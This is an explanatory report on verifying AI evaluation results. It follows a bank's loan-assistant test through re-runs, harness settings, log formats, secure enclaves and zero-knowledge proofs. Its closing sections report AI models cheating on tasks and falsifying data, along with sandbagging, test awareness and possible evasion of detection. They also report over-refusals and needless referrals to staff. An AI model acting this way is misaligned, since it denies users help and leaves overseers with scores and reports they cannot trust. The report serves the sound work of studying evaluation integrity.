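The comparison uses only the 11 questions whose verdict changed, because the 489 with the same verdict in both runs don't show which run was worse. If the assistant is the same as before, each of the 11 was equally likely to change in either direction, like a coin toss. Eleven tosses have 2,048 possible outcomes, and 134 of these are at least as lopsided as 9 to 2. The exact two-sided p-value is therefore 134 divided by 2,048, or about 0.065.

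Researchers often require a p-value below 0.05 before they call a difference real, and neither calculation gives one that low. But neither result shows that the assistant is unchanged. If its true error rate had risen from 1.2% to 2.6%, a comparison of two separate samples of 500 would detect the rise only about 37% of the time.

Reading the 11 answers may help more than another calculation. If seven of the nine new errors quote the same outdated interest rate, the price list has probably changed. If the nine errors are on unrelated topics, ordinary variation is more plausible. The reviewer could also ask those 11 questions again to see which errors recur, but this would not give a new error rate, because any new errors on the other 489 questions would be missed.

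The developer might propose averaging the two runs, which gives 1.9% and a narrow pass under rule A. The bank should refuse unless the plan provided for averaging.

### Agreeing on a tolerance beforehand

The plan should set a tolerance before the re-run, which is the largest gap between the two counts that the bank will accept. Otherwise, the developer can argue that a gap is noise when the bank considers it a failure, and both positions would be reasonable.

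The right tolerance depends on how many verdicts change between runs when the assistant stays the same. The evaluator can measure this by running the 500 questions twice on the day of the test, provided it registers the second run in advance and leaves it out of the overall verdict. If 11 verdicts usually change, an unchanged assistant will exceed a tolerance of five errors about 6.5% of the time. If 20 usually change, it will do so about 26% of the time, and the bank should set a wider tolerance.

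A wide tolerance can hide a real deterioration, so the bank also has to decide what size of change it wants to catch. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 1.2% to 2.6%, it would need about 1,500 questions in each run if it treated the runs as separate samples. A case-by-case comparison would need roughly 900 to 1,000, assuming that verdicts change in the same proportions as in the table. If the bank has only 500 questions, the plan can require the evaluator and the reviewer to ask each one several times. This helps more in a re-run, which concerns only these questions, than in a replication, where the bank also wants to know how the assistant would answer new ones.

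The plan should also set out what happens next. If the gap is within the tolerance and the verdict is the same, the result stands. Otherwise, the reviewer compares the settings and reads the answers that changed. If the reviewer finds no cause, a new test with 2,000 questions can decide the matter, and rule B allows at most 29 errors.

Such a fresh test is a replication, but a replication can also use a different method. Bank staff could pose as customers, ask about real loans over several messages and compare the answers with the signed contracts. A rate near 1.2% would be better evidence than a re-run that matched the original result, because two different tests are unlikely to share the same fault. If the staff found 3%, the evaluator's count could still be correct for its own 500 questions. Before blaming the evaluator, the bank needs to check whether those questions were easier than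 the ones customers ask, or whether the staff concentrated on complicated loans.

### How the harness and budget change a score

Two evaluators can test the same model on the same tasks and get very different scores because they use different harnesses. ARC-AGI-3, the set of puzzle games mentioned above, gives the player no rules or goal. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with ARC Prize's standard harness, which carries forward only the notes the model saves. It scored 99.9% with a second harness that also preserved its reasoning between requests and condensed long histories, and the run cost $19,000 instead of $26,000.

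The next version, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 100%, but *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) notes that it needed a special test set-up to do so.

OpenAI and ARC Prize had already argued about this in July. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* explains that GPT-5.6 Sol had scored only 7.8% with the official harness, which discarded its reasoning after every action. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes one game in which no leading model had got past the first level on the official leaderboard. With the two settings on, GPT-5.6 Sol completed all six levels. ARC Prize replied that it leaves out provider-specific settings to keep comparisons fair.

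Both positions are reasonable, because they concern different claims. A shared harness is better for comparing models under equal conditions, while a customer who can switch on the two settings wants to know what the model does with them. OpenAI's playbook of May 2026 matches the harness to the claim in much this way:

| Claim | Suitable harness | What the report should include |
|---|---|---|
| The system can do a certain task | The strongest set-up that a capable user would reasonably choose | Tools, budget and cost, and why the set-up is realistic |
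| One system is better than another | The same tasks, scoring and budget for both, with harnesses chosen in advance | The shared set-up and its known limits |
| The safeguards withstand attack | The strongest credible attack | The safeguards tested, and the attacker's method and budget |

For the loan claim, the bank wants to know how the assistant usually performs, which does not quite fit any of these. The evaluator should test the assistant through the product customers use, with the same length limits and number of attempts.

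The budget matters most for claims about what a system cannot do. OpenAI advises evaluators to call a score a lower bound if it is still rising at the largest budget they tried, as it was in the AI Security Institute's cyberattack exercises. It also suggests reporting the expected cost of a success. At $20 an attempt, an attack that works only 5% of the time costs an average of $400 per success, which many criminals could afford.

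When an evaluator changes its harness, old and new scores are no longer comparable unless it tests the older systems again. METR retested older systems when it moved its tests to different software and enlarged its set of tasks.

A reviewer who finds 13 errors should therefore compare the harness settings early. If the re-run had a shorter limit on answers, it may have cut off the sentence about early-repayment fees. The statistical tests for a substituted model are worth paying for only if the settings match.

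### What published results leave out

The bank can demand these settings in a contract, but readers of published scores seldom get them. In June 2026 *Evaluation Cards* brought together about 102,000 reported results from 30 organisations, covering 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks. The researchers checked each combination of a model, a benchmark and a measure for the basic settings needed to rerun the test. They found that 96.5% of the 50,461 combinations lacked at least one of these settings.

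This standard was easy to meet. The only basic settings that ordinary tests had to report were the temperature, which was missing from 93.9% of combinations, and the limit on answer length, which was missing from 95.6%. Tests of agents also had to give details of the harness, the plan and the limits on the run, and none of them gave the plan or the limits. The check did not cover seeds or hardware, so even the 3.5% that met the standard may not be fully repeatable.

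In 180 cases, a developer and an outside evaluator had both reported a model's performance on the same benchmark. The outside evaluators disclosed 16.6% of the basic settings on average, and the developers disclosed none. Some evaluators probably recorded the settings without publishing them, or published them where the software that gathered the results did not search, but either way a reader who wants to repeat the test has the same difficulty.

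For 98.2% of the 49,865 model-benchmark pairs, only one party had reported a score. The researchers found 181 groups in which more than one organisation had reported the same measure, and in 94 of these (51.9%) the scores differed by more than 5%.

The 181 groups are a tiny part of the collection, and only 7.2% of all the pairs with more than one reporter diverged by that much, so these results do not show that half of all published scores are unreliable. The 5% threshold also does not account for chance. On a test with 30 problems, two answers make a difference of 6.7 points. Different harnesses could explain other gaps, but readers cannot tell without the settings.

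The paper confirms that the field for a link to a preregistered plan was empty in every record. Readers of this collection therefore cannot find a plan, but some evaluators may have written one. The field belongs to *Evaluation Cards* itself, and the sources it draws on may have nowhere to put such a link.

### Log formats that other people can use

A common file format makes it easier to keep and share these details. Inspect, open-source evaluation software from the UK's AI Security Institute, writes a log of each run with the prompts, answers, scores and configuration. It can also apply a new scorer to a saved log without running the model again.

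Every Eval Ever, a format and public collection launched in February 2026, makes results from different programs comparable. It can convert Inspect logs and hold individual answers as well as totals. Its fields include the temperature, the length limit, the prompt template and whether the developer, an outsider or both ran the test. *Evaluation Cards* takes its data on test runs from this collection, so many of the settings it found missing had fields that evaluators had not filled in.

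Different reports may also call the same model "gpt-4", "gpt-4-0613" or "OpenAI GPT-4", and Every Eval Ever leaves later users to work out which entries refer to the same model. The bank should therefore ask for the full Inspect log, or its equivalent, and the developer's manifest. The International Network also recommends labelling every log with its purpose, so that a reviewer does not mistake a trial run for the final one.

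### What evaluators may withhold

Publishing every log would make checking easy, but it would also make the test public. Developers could train on the questions, and some tests contain instructions that would help an attacker. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from the Canadian government's innovation department (ISED), proposes different levels of detail for the public, for trusted bodies such as government institutes, and for the developer.

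If a test includes dangerous material, such as questions about building weapons, the evaluator can publish how it created and checked the questions, along with some invented examples. It can share methods for breaking safeguards with the developer or a government institute but not with the public. To limit leaks into training data, ISED Canada suggests withholding a large share of the questions, because a developer could use the published ones to generate many similar questions. A much better score on the published questions than on the withheld ones would suggest that the model had been trained on the test.

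For the loan assistant, the public version of the report could contain the rubric, the settings, the error count with its confidence interval, and a few invented questions. A reviewer who has signed a confidentiality agreement should get all 500 transcripts in order to re-score the answers. The developer needs the 6 wrong answers to correct them. But it could easily fix those 6 without improving anything else, which is another reason to draw new questions for the next test.

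ISED Canada's advice on confidence intervals also helps readers who see only the public version. In its example, a model that answers 83 of 100 questions correctly has a 95% confidence interval from 74% to 89%. A reader who knows this can tell, without seeing the questions, that another model's score of 87 is weak evidence that it is better.

### After a model has been retired

After a provider withdraws a model, a reviewer can still re-score the saved answers, check the totals and look for missing records. As long as somebody keeps the transcripts, the reviewer can find scoring errors such as those Liu found in two leaderboards.

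Whether a re-run is possible depends on who has the weights. If they are public, the bank can keep its own copy, along with the software that ran the model. If the original test used a repeatable mode, the same version on the same type of chip should reproduce the answers word for word. A match would also be strong evidence that the evaluator did not invent them.

If the developer rented a closed model, only the provider could run it after it is retired, and the provider may have no reason to. The bank should finish anything that needs the live assistant, including the reviewer's re-run, before the retirement date. *Evaluation Cards* has a field for whether a model or benchmark is still in use, but it is empty in every record, as is the preregistration field, so a reader of old scores may not learn from the records that a model has been retired.

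Testing the replacement model cannot substitute for re-running the evaluation on the original model. If the new version makes 3 errors on fresh questions, the bank learns something useful about that version, but the old count of 6 errors becomes no more or less credible.

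## Verifying a result when the model and the test are secret

A reviewer can reconstruct a test only with access to the transcripts and the assistant. For some tests, neither the model's owner nor the evaluator wants to share anything. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) explains that owners guard model weights closely because models cost so much to train. Evaluators keep their questions secret so that they can reuse them.

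The evaluator usually concedes and sends its questions to the developer's servers under a contract that forbids the developer from keeping them. In *Double Blind Evals*, Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026) know of no outside evaluator that has received a leading model's weights to protect a test. A bank that trusts neither side then gets a score without being able to read the questions or inspect the model.

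### How sealed hardware runs a secret test

A trusted execution environment, or enclave, is a part of a computer that even the computer's owner cannot look into. The chip encrypts everything the enclave holds in memory, using a key that the chip creates when the enclave starts and destroys when it shuts down. Each chip has its own secret signing key. The manufacturer publishes certificates for the matching public keys, so anyone can recognise a genuine chip's signature.

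Suppose the evaluator of the loan assistant wants to reuse its 500 questions and will not let the developer see them. They could proceed like this:

1. The developer and the evaluator agree on the software that will run in the enclave. It accepts a model and a test, runs one against the other, releases the result and shuts down.
2. One of them rents a suitable machine and starts the software. The machine hashes each layer as it loads, from the firmware upwards. Engineers call these hashes measurements.
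3. Each party sends the enclave a random number. The enclave returns an attestation, which contains the measurements, the random number and a new public key, all signed by the chip.
4. Each party checks that the signature comes from a genuine chip, that the measurements match the agreed software, and that the random number is its own. The last check rules out a recording of an older reply.
5. The developer encrypts the assistant for the enclave and uploads it. The evaluator does the same with the questions, the rubric and the grader. The enclave hashes everything it receives.
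6. The enclave runs the test and signs a statement that joins the result to the hashes of the assistant, the test and the software.
7. The parties publish the statement in a transparency log. The bank compares the hashes with the developer's manifest and the evaluator's earlier commitment.

A measurement is only useful if people can tell which software it belongs to. Trask and colleagues therefore build their software so that anyone can compile the public source code and get an identical file with the same hash. If someone substituted a different program, one honest person could expose it by rebuilding the software and publishing the mismatch.

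Both sides may also want to keep some of their code secret, such as the code the developer uses to run the model efficiently. In Trask and colleagues' design, a party can hide parts of its code, and the enclave lets those parts call only approved functions, none of which can send data out. The other side therefore knows that the hidden code cannot leak its secrets, even though it cannot read that code.

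If the enclave releases only a total score to keep the question bank secret, nobody can rescore the answers, so a faulty rubric would be much harder to find. To allow rescoring, the evaluator could have the enclave encrypt the transcripts for one reviewer whom both sides accept. The grader must also run inside the enclave, because using a grader rented from another company would reveal the questions to that company.

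### Attestable Audits

Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, built a working version of this idea at the University of Cambridge. They set six security goals:

| Goal | What it would mean for the loan test |
|---|---|
| Model verifiability | The signed statement includes hashes of the assistant's weights and code |
| Audit verifiability | The statement ties the result to an approved version of the test |
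| Confidentiality | The evaluator never sees the weights, and the developer never sees the questions |
| Transparency | Anyone can look up the hashes and rebuild the enclave's software |
| Statelessness | Nothing from one session remains in memory for the next |
| Output verifiability | A customer can check that an answer came from the tested assistant |

Under the last goal, the model would also run in an enclave when it serves customers after the audit, and each reply would come with a signed statement linking the question, the answer, the model and the audit result. The bank would then not need the statistical identity tests.

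Schnabl and colleagues assume that attackers can intercept, alter or fake messages. They also allow for attackers who control the machine and can copy its memory, return it to an earlier state or deduce secrets from side effects such as timing. They exclude attacks that only stop the service. Everyone has to trust the hardware vendor, which in their prototype is Amazon's cloud business.

The prototype used Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, with its weights compressed to 4 bits. The researchers gave it 500 prompts from each of three tests, covering general knowledge, summarising and toxic conversations. It answered 51.4% of the knowledge questions correctly, compared with 58.9% for the uncompressed model on an ordinary graphics chip (GPU). The enclave probably did not cause that gap, because the compressed model scored 52.6% and 48.6% in two runs on ordinary processors without an enclave.

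Amazon's enclaves had no GPU, so the model produced only 1.84 tokens a second, compared with 202 on the GPU. Generating 100,000 tokens cost $5.80 instead of $0.12, or about 48 times as much. The paper's headline figure of 21.7 times matches the cost of an ordinary processor without an enclave, relative to the GPU. Schnabl and colleagues expect an overhead as low as five times with GPUs that support enclaves.

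The prototype costs many times more to run than the GPU, but the total cost can still be small. If each of the 500 loan answers were 300 tokens long, the prototype would take about 23 hours and cost about $8.70 to produce them, while the GPU would take 12 minutes and cost 18 cents. The engineers who set up the enclave would cost far more than the computing.

### From five rows of public data to a secret model

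OpenMined, a non-profit that develops privacy software, tried the method in 2024 with staff from Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute. OpenMined's *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* describes a small trial on an NVIDIA H100, a GPU that supports enclaves. GPT-2, an open model from 2019, stood in for one of Anthropic's models, and the test consisted of five rows from a public biology dataset. The trial helped to identify missing security features, but neither Anthropic nor the institute had any secrets to protect in it.

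The first test with real secrets on both sides came two years later. In August 2026, *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) reported that outsiders had tested Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, one of Google's smaller models, in this way. The model ran on a single H100 GPU. AVERI, a research institute for AI auditing, used unpublished prompts from a safety test run by the industry group MLCommons. Singapore's AI Safety Institute used its own prompts, designed to draw out content that would be harmful in Singapore. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, the evaluators could not see the weights, and Google DeepMind could not see the prompts or the responses.

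The pilot is good evidence that large organisations will entrust real secrets to an enclave. It is weaker evidence of independence, because Google owned both the model and the cloud in which the test ran. An enclave is meant to stop a cloud provider from looking inside unless the chip's manufacturer helps it. The evaluators therefore relied on their own checks of the software and on the chip makers to protect their secrets, while the company they were testing had physical control of the machine. The paper lists Trask at both Google and OpenMined, but its authors also include members of the evaluators' staff.

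Trask and colleagues say the extra computing is less than 5%, citing a 2023 NVIDIA article. That is far below the Cambridge prototype's overhead, mainly because the model ran on a GPU.

Whoever rents the machine can switch it off if a test seems to be going badly. The evaluator should therefore register enclave runs in advance, like any other runs, and account for any that stopped early.

NIST is also collaborating with OpenMined on evaluations that protect both the developer's model and the owner of the test data.

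### Proving a calculation without revealing it

A zero-knowledge proof lets someone show that a statement is true without revealing why it is true. Suppose a bank's customer asks a model whether a certain loan can be repaid early without a fee. The developer wants to prove that the first word of the committed model's reply is "No". It could publish the weights and let the bank repeat the calculation, but it wants to keep the weights secret.

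Many recent systems work roughly like this:

1. The developer publishes a commitment to the weights.
2. It runs the model and records every intermediate number, up to the final scores that make "No" the most probable word. Each number must follow from earlier ones by a fixed rule, such as an addition or a multiplication.
3. It turns the record into mathematical curves (polynomials) and commits to those as well.
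4. The bank's software picks random points, the developer reveals the values there, and the software checks that they obey the rules.

A few points are enough because different curves seldom meet. Two different straight lines cross at most once, and two different curves that each encode 1,000 numbers meet at no more than 999 points. If the developer changed a single number in the record, the new curve would differ from the original almost everywhere. With two billion points to choose from, a check at one random point would miss the change less than once in two million attempts. The developer mixes random numbers into the curves before committing to them, so that the disclosed values reveal nothing about the weights.

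In practice, a hash of the developer's own messages determines the points. The developer cannot control which points result, and anyone can check the finished proof later without contacting the developer.

The rules have to hold exactly, and ordinary model arithmetic introduces small rounding differences, so the developer has to convert the model to whole numbers first. This changes some of its answers. In *Sable* (Solberg, 2026), the whole-number version of one model chose the same next token as the original at only 86.3% of positions. The bank would therefore have to test the converted model and give that version to customers.

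### The largest models proved so far

In 2024, South and colleagues proposed using zero-knowledge proofs for evaluations in *Verifiable Evaluations of Machine Learning Models Using zkSNARKs*. A developer would prove that its model produced each answer, then combine the proofs into a checkable claim about the model's score, while keeping the weights private. A year later, Schnabl and colleagues dismissed this approach as orders of magnitude slower than using an enclave. As recently as April 2026, Bicakci called proofs for models with tens of billions of parameters "computationally prohibitive" in *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model*.

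Two systems published in November 2026 have overtaken that judgement. Solberg's Sable proves the output of Qwen2.5-32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters. FlashProve, which Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) introduced, handles Llama 4 Maverick, which has 400.7 billion parameters but uses only about 16 billion of them for each token. An older system, zkLLM, shows how far the field has come:

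| System | Model | What the proof covers | Time to prove | Size of proof | Time to verify | Hides the weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM (2024) | Llama-2-7B | One run of the model | 388 seconds | 0.18 MB | 2.4 seconds | Yes |
| Sable (2026) | Qwen2.5-32B | 4,096 tokens | 92.5 seconds | 141 MB | 19 seconds | No |
| FlashProve (2026) | Llama 4 Maverick | One token after a prompt of 1,024 | 58.8 seconds | 18.8 MB | About 21 seconds | Yes |

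The zkLLM figures come from *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026). FlashProve's times come from *Maverick* (2026), a paper on a competing method that happens to share the Llama model's name.

The times are not directly comparable because the proofs cover different amounts of text. Sable's proof covers a whole reply, including the random choice of each token and where the model stopped. It costs 6.4 cents for a request of 4,096 tokens. But each proof reveals a little about the calculation, and about 20,000 proofs would reveal a closed model's weights, so Solberg recommends Sable for open models.

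FlashProve keeps the weights hidden, but by default it checks only one token, like the "No" in the example. An optional mode checks every token of a saved reply against a looser standard. Solberg points out that FlashProve does not check random choices and that a reply still passes after someone cuts it short. That could matter a great deal if the missing last sentence of a loan answer mentioned the fee.

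With Sable, proving takes 41 to 50 times as long as running the same model. With FlashProve, it takes 70 to 95 times as long (Pogorelec, 2026, *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*). That is practical for a test of 500 questions. FlashProve processes about 111 tokens a second on one H100 when it handles texts in batches. If each question and answer fitted into 1,024 tokens, and the optional mode ran at the same speed, the whole test would take about 77 minutes. The bank would have 9.4 gigabytes of proofs, which would take about three hours to verify one after another.

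Lighter methods weaken the guarantee or require more from the customer. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* checks only a sample of the calculation, which the bank can verify in about 12 milliseconds, but it reveals some of the weights. With *Maverick*, the server only runs the model, and the customer's computer does the checking, which requires storing 3.3 gigabytes of data for Llama 4.

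None of these proofs keeps the test secret from the developer, which has to run the model on the questions to prove the answers. Methods that calculate on encrypted questions exist, but Bicakci considers them several orders of magnitude too slow for language models. A proof that the model gave an answer also does not show that the answer was right, so the developer would need a second proof, for the grader, to prove the error count. Even a flawless proof is of little use if the developer had already seen the questions when it committed to the model, as Luck and colleagues showed with certified models that failed on fresh data.

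### Enclave, proof or trusted visitor

The traditional alternative is to send in an evaluator whom both sides trust, as Anthropic did when it gave METR's staff desks and equipment.

| | Enclave | Zero-knowledge proof | Evaluator on site |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whom the bank has to trust | The chip maker, and whoever checked the enclave's software | The mathematics, and the software that verifies the proof | The evaluator's honesty and skill, and the developer to show the real system |
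| Who can read the questions | The evaluator | The evaluator and the developer | The evaluator, and the developer if the test runs on its computers |
| Extra cost | From under 5% more computing on a GPU to 48 times on Amazon's processors, plus engineering | 41 to 95 times the computing, plus engineering | Weeks or months of expert time |
| Largest model in the trials above | Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, on one GPU | Llama 4 Maverick, 400.7 billion parameters | No limit |
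| Tests with tools | Only if the tools also run inside | Covers the model's calculations but not the tools' replies | Suitable |
| Main weaknesses | Flaws in chips or in the approved software | Requires a converted model; programming errors in the prover or verifier | Conflicts of interest, leaks and refused requests |

Tool use is a serious obstacle for both technical methods. The developer could load the loan assistant's price list into the enclave along with the model, but an agent that browses the web or sends email needs an outside connection, which could leak the test questions or the model's weights. A zero-knowledge proof treats the result of a price-list lookup as an input, so someone else has to confirm that the result is genuine.

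A visitor can deal with all this and notice things that nobody thought to measure, such as an abandoned test, but the bank has to take the visitor's word for much of it. An attestation is narrower and easier to check. It shows which model and rubric processed which input, but in Bicakci's words, it "does not certify that the model made a good decision". The bank could use both, with a person to judge the rubric and the questions and an enclave to show that the agreed test ran.

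### If someone breaks the chip

The main objection to enclaves is that their security depends on hardware that attackers can physically access. Researchers have repeatedly found ways to read or disturb protected memory, and Schnabl and colleagues cite attacks from 2021, 2024 and 2025. An attacker who extracted a chip's signing key could sign a convincing attestation for a test that never took place. The parties must also trust the chip's lowest layers of software, which are secret and which nobody outside the manufacturer can rebuild.

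Manufacturers can repair many flaws. The attestation includes the version of the chip's own software, so an evaluator can refuse any version with a known flaw. Trask and colleagues add that the secret layers are identical for every customer, which makes it hard to aim a hidden change at one of them. This does not help against a flaw that only the attacker knows.

Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the same test on chips from different manufacturers, so that a forger would have to break all of them to fake a matching result. This weakens secrecy, because each chip holds a copy of the weights and the questions, and an attacker needs to break only one to steal them. The parties should therefore decide whether they fear a false result more than a leak.

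A neutral data centre would also reduce the risk, since many attacks require physical access. Scher and Thiergart considered treaties between governments in 2024. They doubted that existing chips could withstand attacks by a well-resourced state, but noted that physical inspections can often substitute for missing technology. The loan assistant's developer has much less to gain than a state and would probably find it easier to influence the rubric than to extract a key from a chip.

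The alternatives to an enclave are not safe either. *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box* (2025) lists model theft, manipulation and data theft among the risks of any remote evaluation. Even an enclave that may have a flaw protects the test questions better than a developer's promise to delete them.

### When a signed report is enough

For its 500 loan questions, the bank can use a signed report from an independent evaluator, with a dated plan, registered runs and hashed records. This addresses the bank's main doubts and costs less than an enclave or a proof. It does not need either of those because it draws new questions for each test, so it loses little if the developer reads the old ones, and its reviewer can see all the transcripts under a confidentiality agreement.

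The developer might be unable to offer more anyway. If it rents its model, only the model's provider could load the weights into an enclave or produce a proof, and one bank is unlikely to persuade a large AI company to do that for a test of early-repayment fees.

An enclave is easier to justify when a test is expensive to replace. If specialists paid $90 an hour take 20 minutes to write and check each question, a set of 500 costs $15,000. A banking association that wanted to test 20 developers' assistants with fresh questions each time would spend $300,000. With an enclave, it could use one secret set for all of them, and the saving might pay for the engineering. It should still retire the set eventually, because developers can learn a little about it even from published totals.

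A test of whether a model can help build a weapon may contain material that the evaluator is not allowed to show a private company, and the company may be unwilling to give a government the model's weights. If two governments had to check each other's models, they might not accept each other's choice of evaluator. Brundage and colleagues include attestation in their highest assurance level for this reason.

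The bank could also ask for attestation for a more ordinary reason, to confirm after launch that customers get the assistant that passed. If the model's provider already offers this as a standard service, the bank should accept it and have its own staff check the signature, the measurements and the random number, because an unchecked attestation gives no more assurance than a product name.

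## What a verified result can still get wrong

An enclave or a signed report can show that the agreed test ran on the agreed assistant, but not that the bank agreed on the right test. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to protect construct validity, which means that a test measures what it is meant to measure, and ecological validity, which means that its conditions resemble real use.

The loan test would have two weaknesses even if every hash matched. Its rubric counts a $20 mistake the same as one that leads a customer into an unaffordable loan, although the bank cares far more about the second. The plan also allows only one answer per question, while real customers ask follow-up questions. If a typical conversation contains four answers, each with an independent 1.2% chance of a material error, about 4.7% of customers will get at least one. To find these problems, a reviewer has to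 compare the rubric with past complaints and the test questions with real conversations.

### Test cases unlike real use

Many safety tests deliberately use hard cases. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report for a model released in September, warns that some of its error rates do not represent average use, because OpenAI built the tests around conversations that its earlier models handled badly. Such a test can show which of two models is better, but not how many customers will get a wrong answer.

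OpenAI also tried to make its testing closer to real use. It took 54,218 past coding tasks from its own staff, kept each conversation up to the final step, and had the new model produce that step while software imitated the tools' replies. To check how realistic this was, it showed another model the original and imitated version of each task and asked which was real. The judge chose the imitation 42.6% of the time; 50% would mean it could not tell them apart. Even a realistic test becomes outdated as users' requests change, as OpenAI noted in its report on GPT-5.5. The bank can compare the topics, length and number of follow-ups in its 500 questions with those in messages from a small pilot.

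Contamination is a different problem, which occurs when the system has already seen the test questions or close copies of them. A developer can also prepare for a test without seeing it. The essay *How to game the METR plot* says that training on cybersecurity contests might raise a model's result, because METR drew many of its tasks from a collection with published descriptions and had only a few tasks in some ranges of difficulty. OpenAI suggests checking whether a model can reproduce details of a task before it starts to solve it. The bank's fresh questions remove most of this risk.

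### Refusals and weak elicitation

A system can also score lower on a test than its abilities allow. SecureBio, which tests models' knowledge of biology, found that Opus 4 and GPT-5.4 refused 35–90% of the questions in some of its tests but scored higher than a newer model on the questions they answered. Suppose a model refuses 60 of 100 questions and gets 36 of the other 40 right. Its score is 36% if refusals count as wrong answers and 90% if they are excluded. Someone worried about misuse needs to see both figures.

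Weak elicitation has the same effect, and a higher score under a better harness or a larger budget would reveal it. Apollo Research (2026) explains that the EU's code of practice asks developers to use methods that reduce the risk of deliberate underperformance, and to allow a safety margin for what the tests missed. Refusals matter more for the bank, because an assistant that sends every difficult customer to staff will make few errors.

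### When the score rewards a shortcut

METR's estimate for GPT-5.4 shows how much reward hacking can distort a result. According to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR measures how long skilled people need for each of more than a hundred software tasks, then runs a model six times on each task. It fits a curve to the results to estimate the task length at which the model would succeed half the time. METR uses language models, keyword searches and staff to flag suspicious runs, and several people review those runs before it settles the scores.

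Excluding the successes that came from reward hacking cut GPT-5.4's estimate from about 13 hours to about 6. Only reading what the model did exposed the reward hacking. Intact transcripts would not have prevented the higher figure, and a reviewer who re-ran the test with the same automatic scorer might well have got about 13 hours again.

*Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) reports a similar gap from an audit of 1,518 attempts by 22 models at cybersecurity tasks. When not warned against cheating, the models passed 41.5% of the tasks on average but honestly solved only 26.1%. Some looked up published solutions or read the answer from the test's own files. The strictest warning reduced the rate of cheating from 33.0% to 8.5%, but four models cheated more when warned. Evaluators therefore still need to read the transcripts, even when the prompt forbids cheating.

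Sometimes reviewers find the cheating and still cannot settle on a figure. METR (2026) detected more cheating by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol than by any public model it had tested with the same harness. The estimate depended almost entirely on how METR counted those runs:

| Treatment of runs with cheating | Estimated task length | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
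| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Not reported |

METR did not consider any of these figures robust. It relied instead on the long-term trend and on other test scores from OpenAI to judge that the model was not far ahead of its rivals.

### An exploit discovered halfway through

A rubric can reward a bad habit even without any attempt to cheat. On HealthBench Professional, a test of medical answers, longer answers have more chances to meet the criteria. OpenAI therefore deducts 1.47 points for every 500 characters beyond 2,000, which lowered GPT-5.5's score from 57.2 to 51.8. The loan rubric counts errors, so it instead favours an assistant that says very little.

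Suppose that after 250 questions, the evaluator notices that the assistant often replies, "The fee depends on your contract, so please ask a member of staff", even when the price list contains the answer. That reply doesn't count as an error under rubric 1.0. If the evaluator keeps to the rubric, it will give a good score to an assistant that avoids the question. If it rewrites the rubric during the evaluation, the bank loses its protection against an evaluator that changes the rules to get the result it wants.

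Brundage and colleagues want a standard process that still lets auditors adjust the scope as problems emerge. METR's usual rule offers a way to do both, because it disqualifies cheating in general without listing each trick in advance. The loan plan could likewise require a separate count of all answers that avoid an error by withholding available information.

When the evaluator notices the pattern, it should record the time and finish the run without changing it. People who do not know the running total can then decide which answers belong in the second count. If they find 40, the report would list 6 material errors under rubric 1.0 and 40 needless referrals, so 46 of the 500 answers (9.2%) failed the customer in some way. Any amendment would follow the rules already in the plan. The original verdict on errors stands, but the bank can consider the referrals when deciding what to do with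 the assistant.

### Systems that recognise a test

Apollo's test of GPT-5.5 for sandbagging gave a reassuring result that is hard to interpret. Even with an incentive to fail, the model answered every question correctly in two versions of the test and 99.6% in a third. But its reasoning showed moderate or stronger signs of test awareness in 52% of the samples with that incentive and in none of the comparison samples, so the incentive itself may have revealed to the model that it was being tested.

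Because nearly all the answers were correct, the model must also have answered correctly in most of the samples without such signs. This is mild evidence that recognising the test did not cause the good behaviour. The evidence would be stronger if awareness always appeared in the text, but Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos 5 does not always put its awareness into words. According to Forkast, Apollo similarly said of GPT-5.6 Sol that fewer written signs could mean either less awareness or awareness that evaluators cannot see.

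Test results have not become easier to interpret with later models. Apollo found written signs of test awareness in 50.6% of GPT-6 Astra's samples at the highest reasoning setting. At the next setting down, the figure was 41.1%, compared with 27.7% for GPT-5.5. In one of these tests, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, while GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 36 of 100. But Apollo, which had three days for the work, concluded that the low rates were not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment. OpenAI also found that Astra's reasoning was less likely than its predecessor's to reveal misbehaviour, so reading that reasoning is becoming a weaker check.

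A more direct check is to change what the system believes and see whether its behaviour changes. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) added one sentence to a task, telling the model that it was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2's rate of cheating fell from 34% to 7%, while Fable 5.1's fell only from 57% to 53%. The experiment took a couple of days and used one artificial task, and peralice calls the findings very tentative. But it measures how test awareness changes behaviour, which counting instances of awareness does not. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) criticises Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos 5.2 for this omission. Anthropic linked the model's awareness of a test to a concrete choice in 43% of audit transcripts, but gave little indication of whether the awareness made its behaviour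 better or worse, or by how much.

*A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) describes a report that the newest OpenAI and Anthropic models are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks. These models may be more honest, but METR warned in June that a sharp fall in visible misbehaviour could make it more worried, because models might have learned to avoid detection. METR had found GPT-5.6 Sol's open cheating somewhat reassuring because OpenAI had noticed and reported it.

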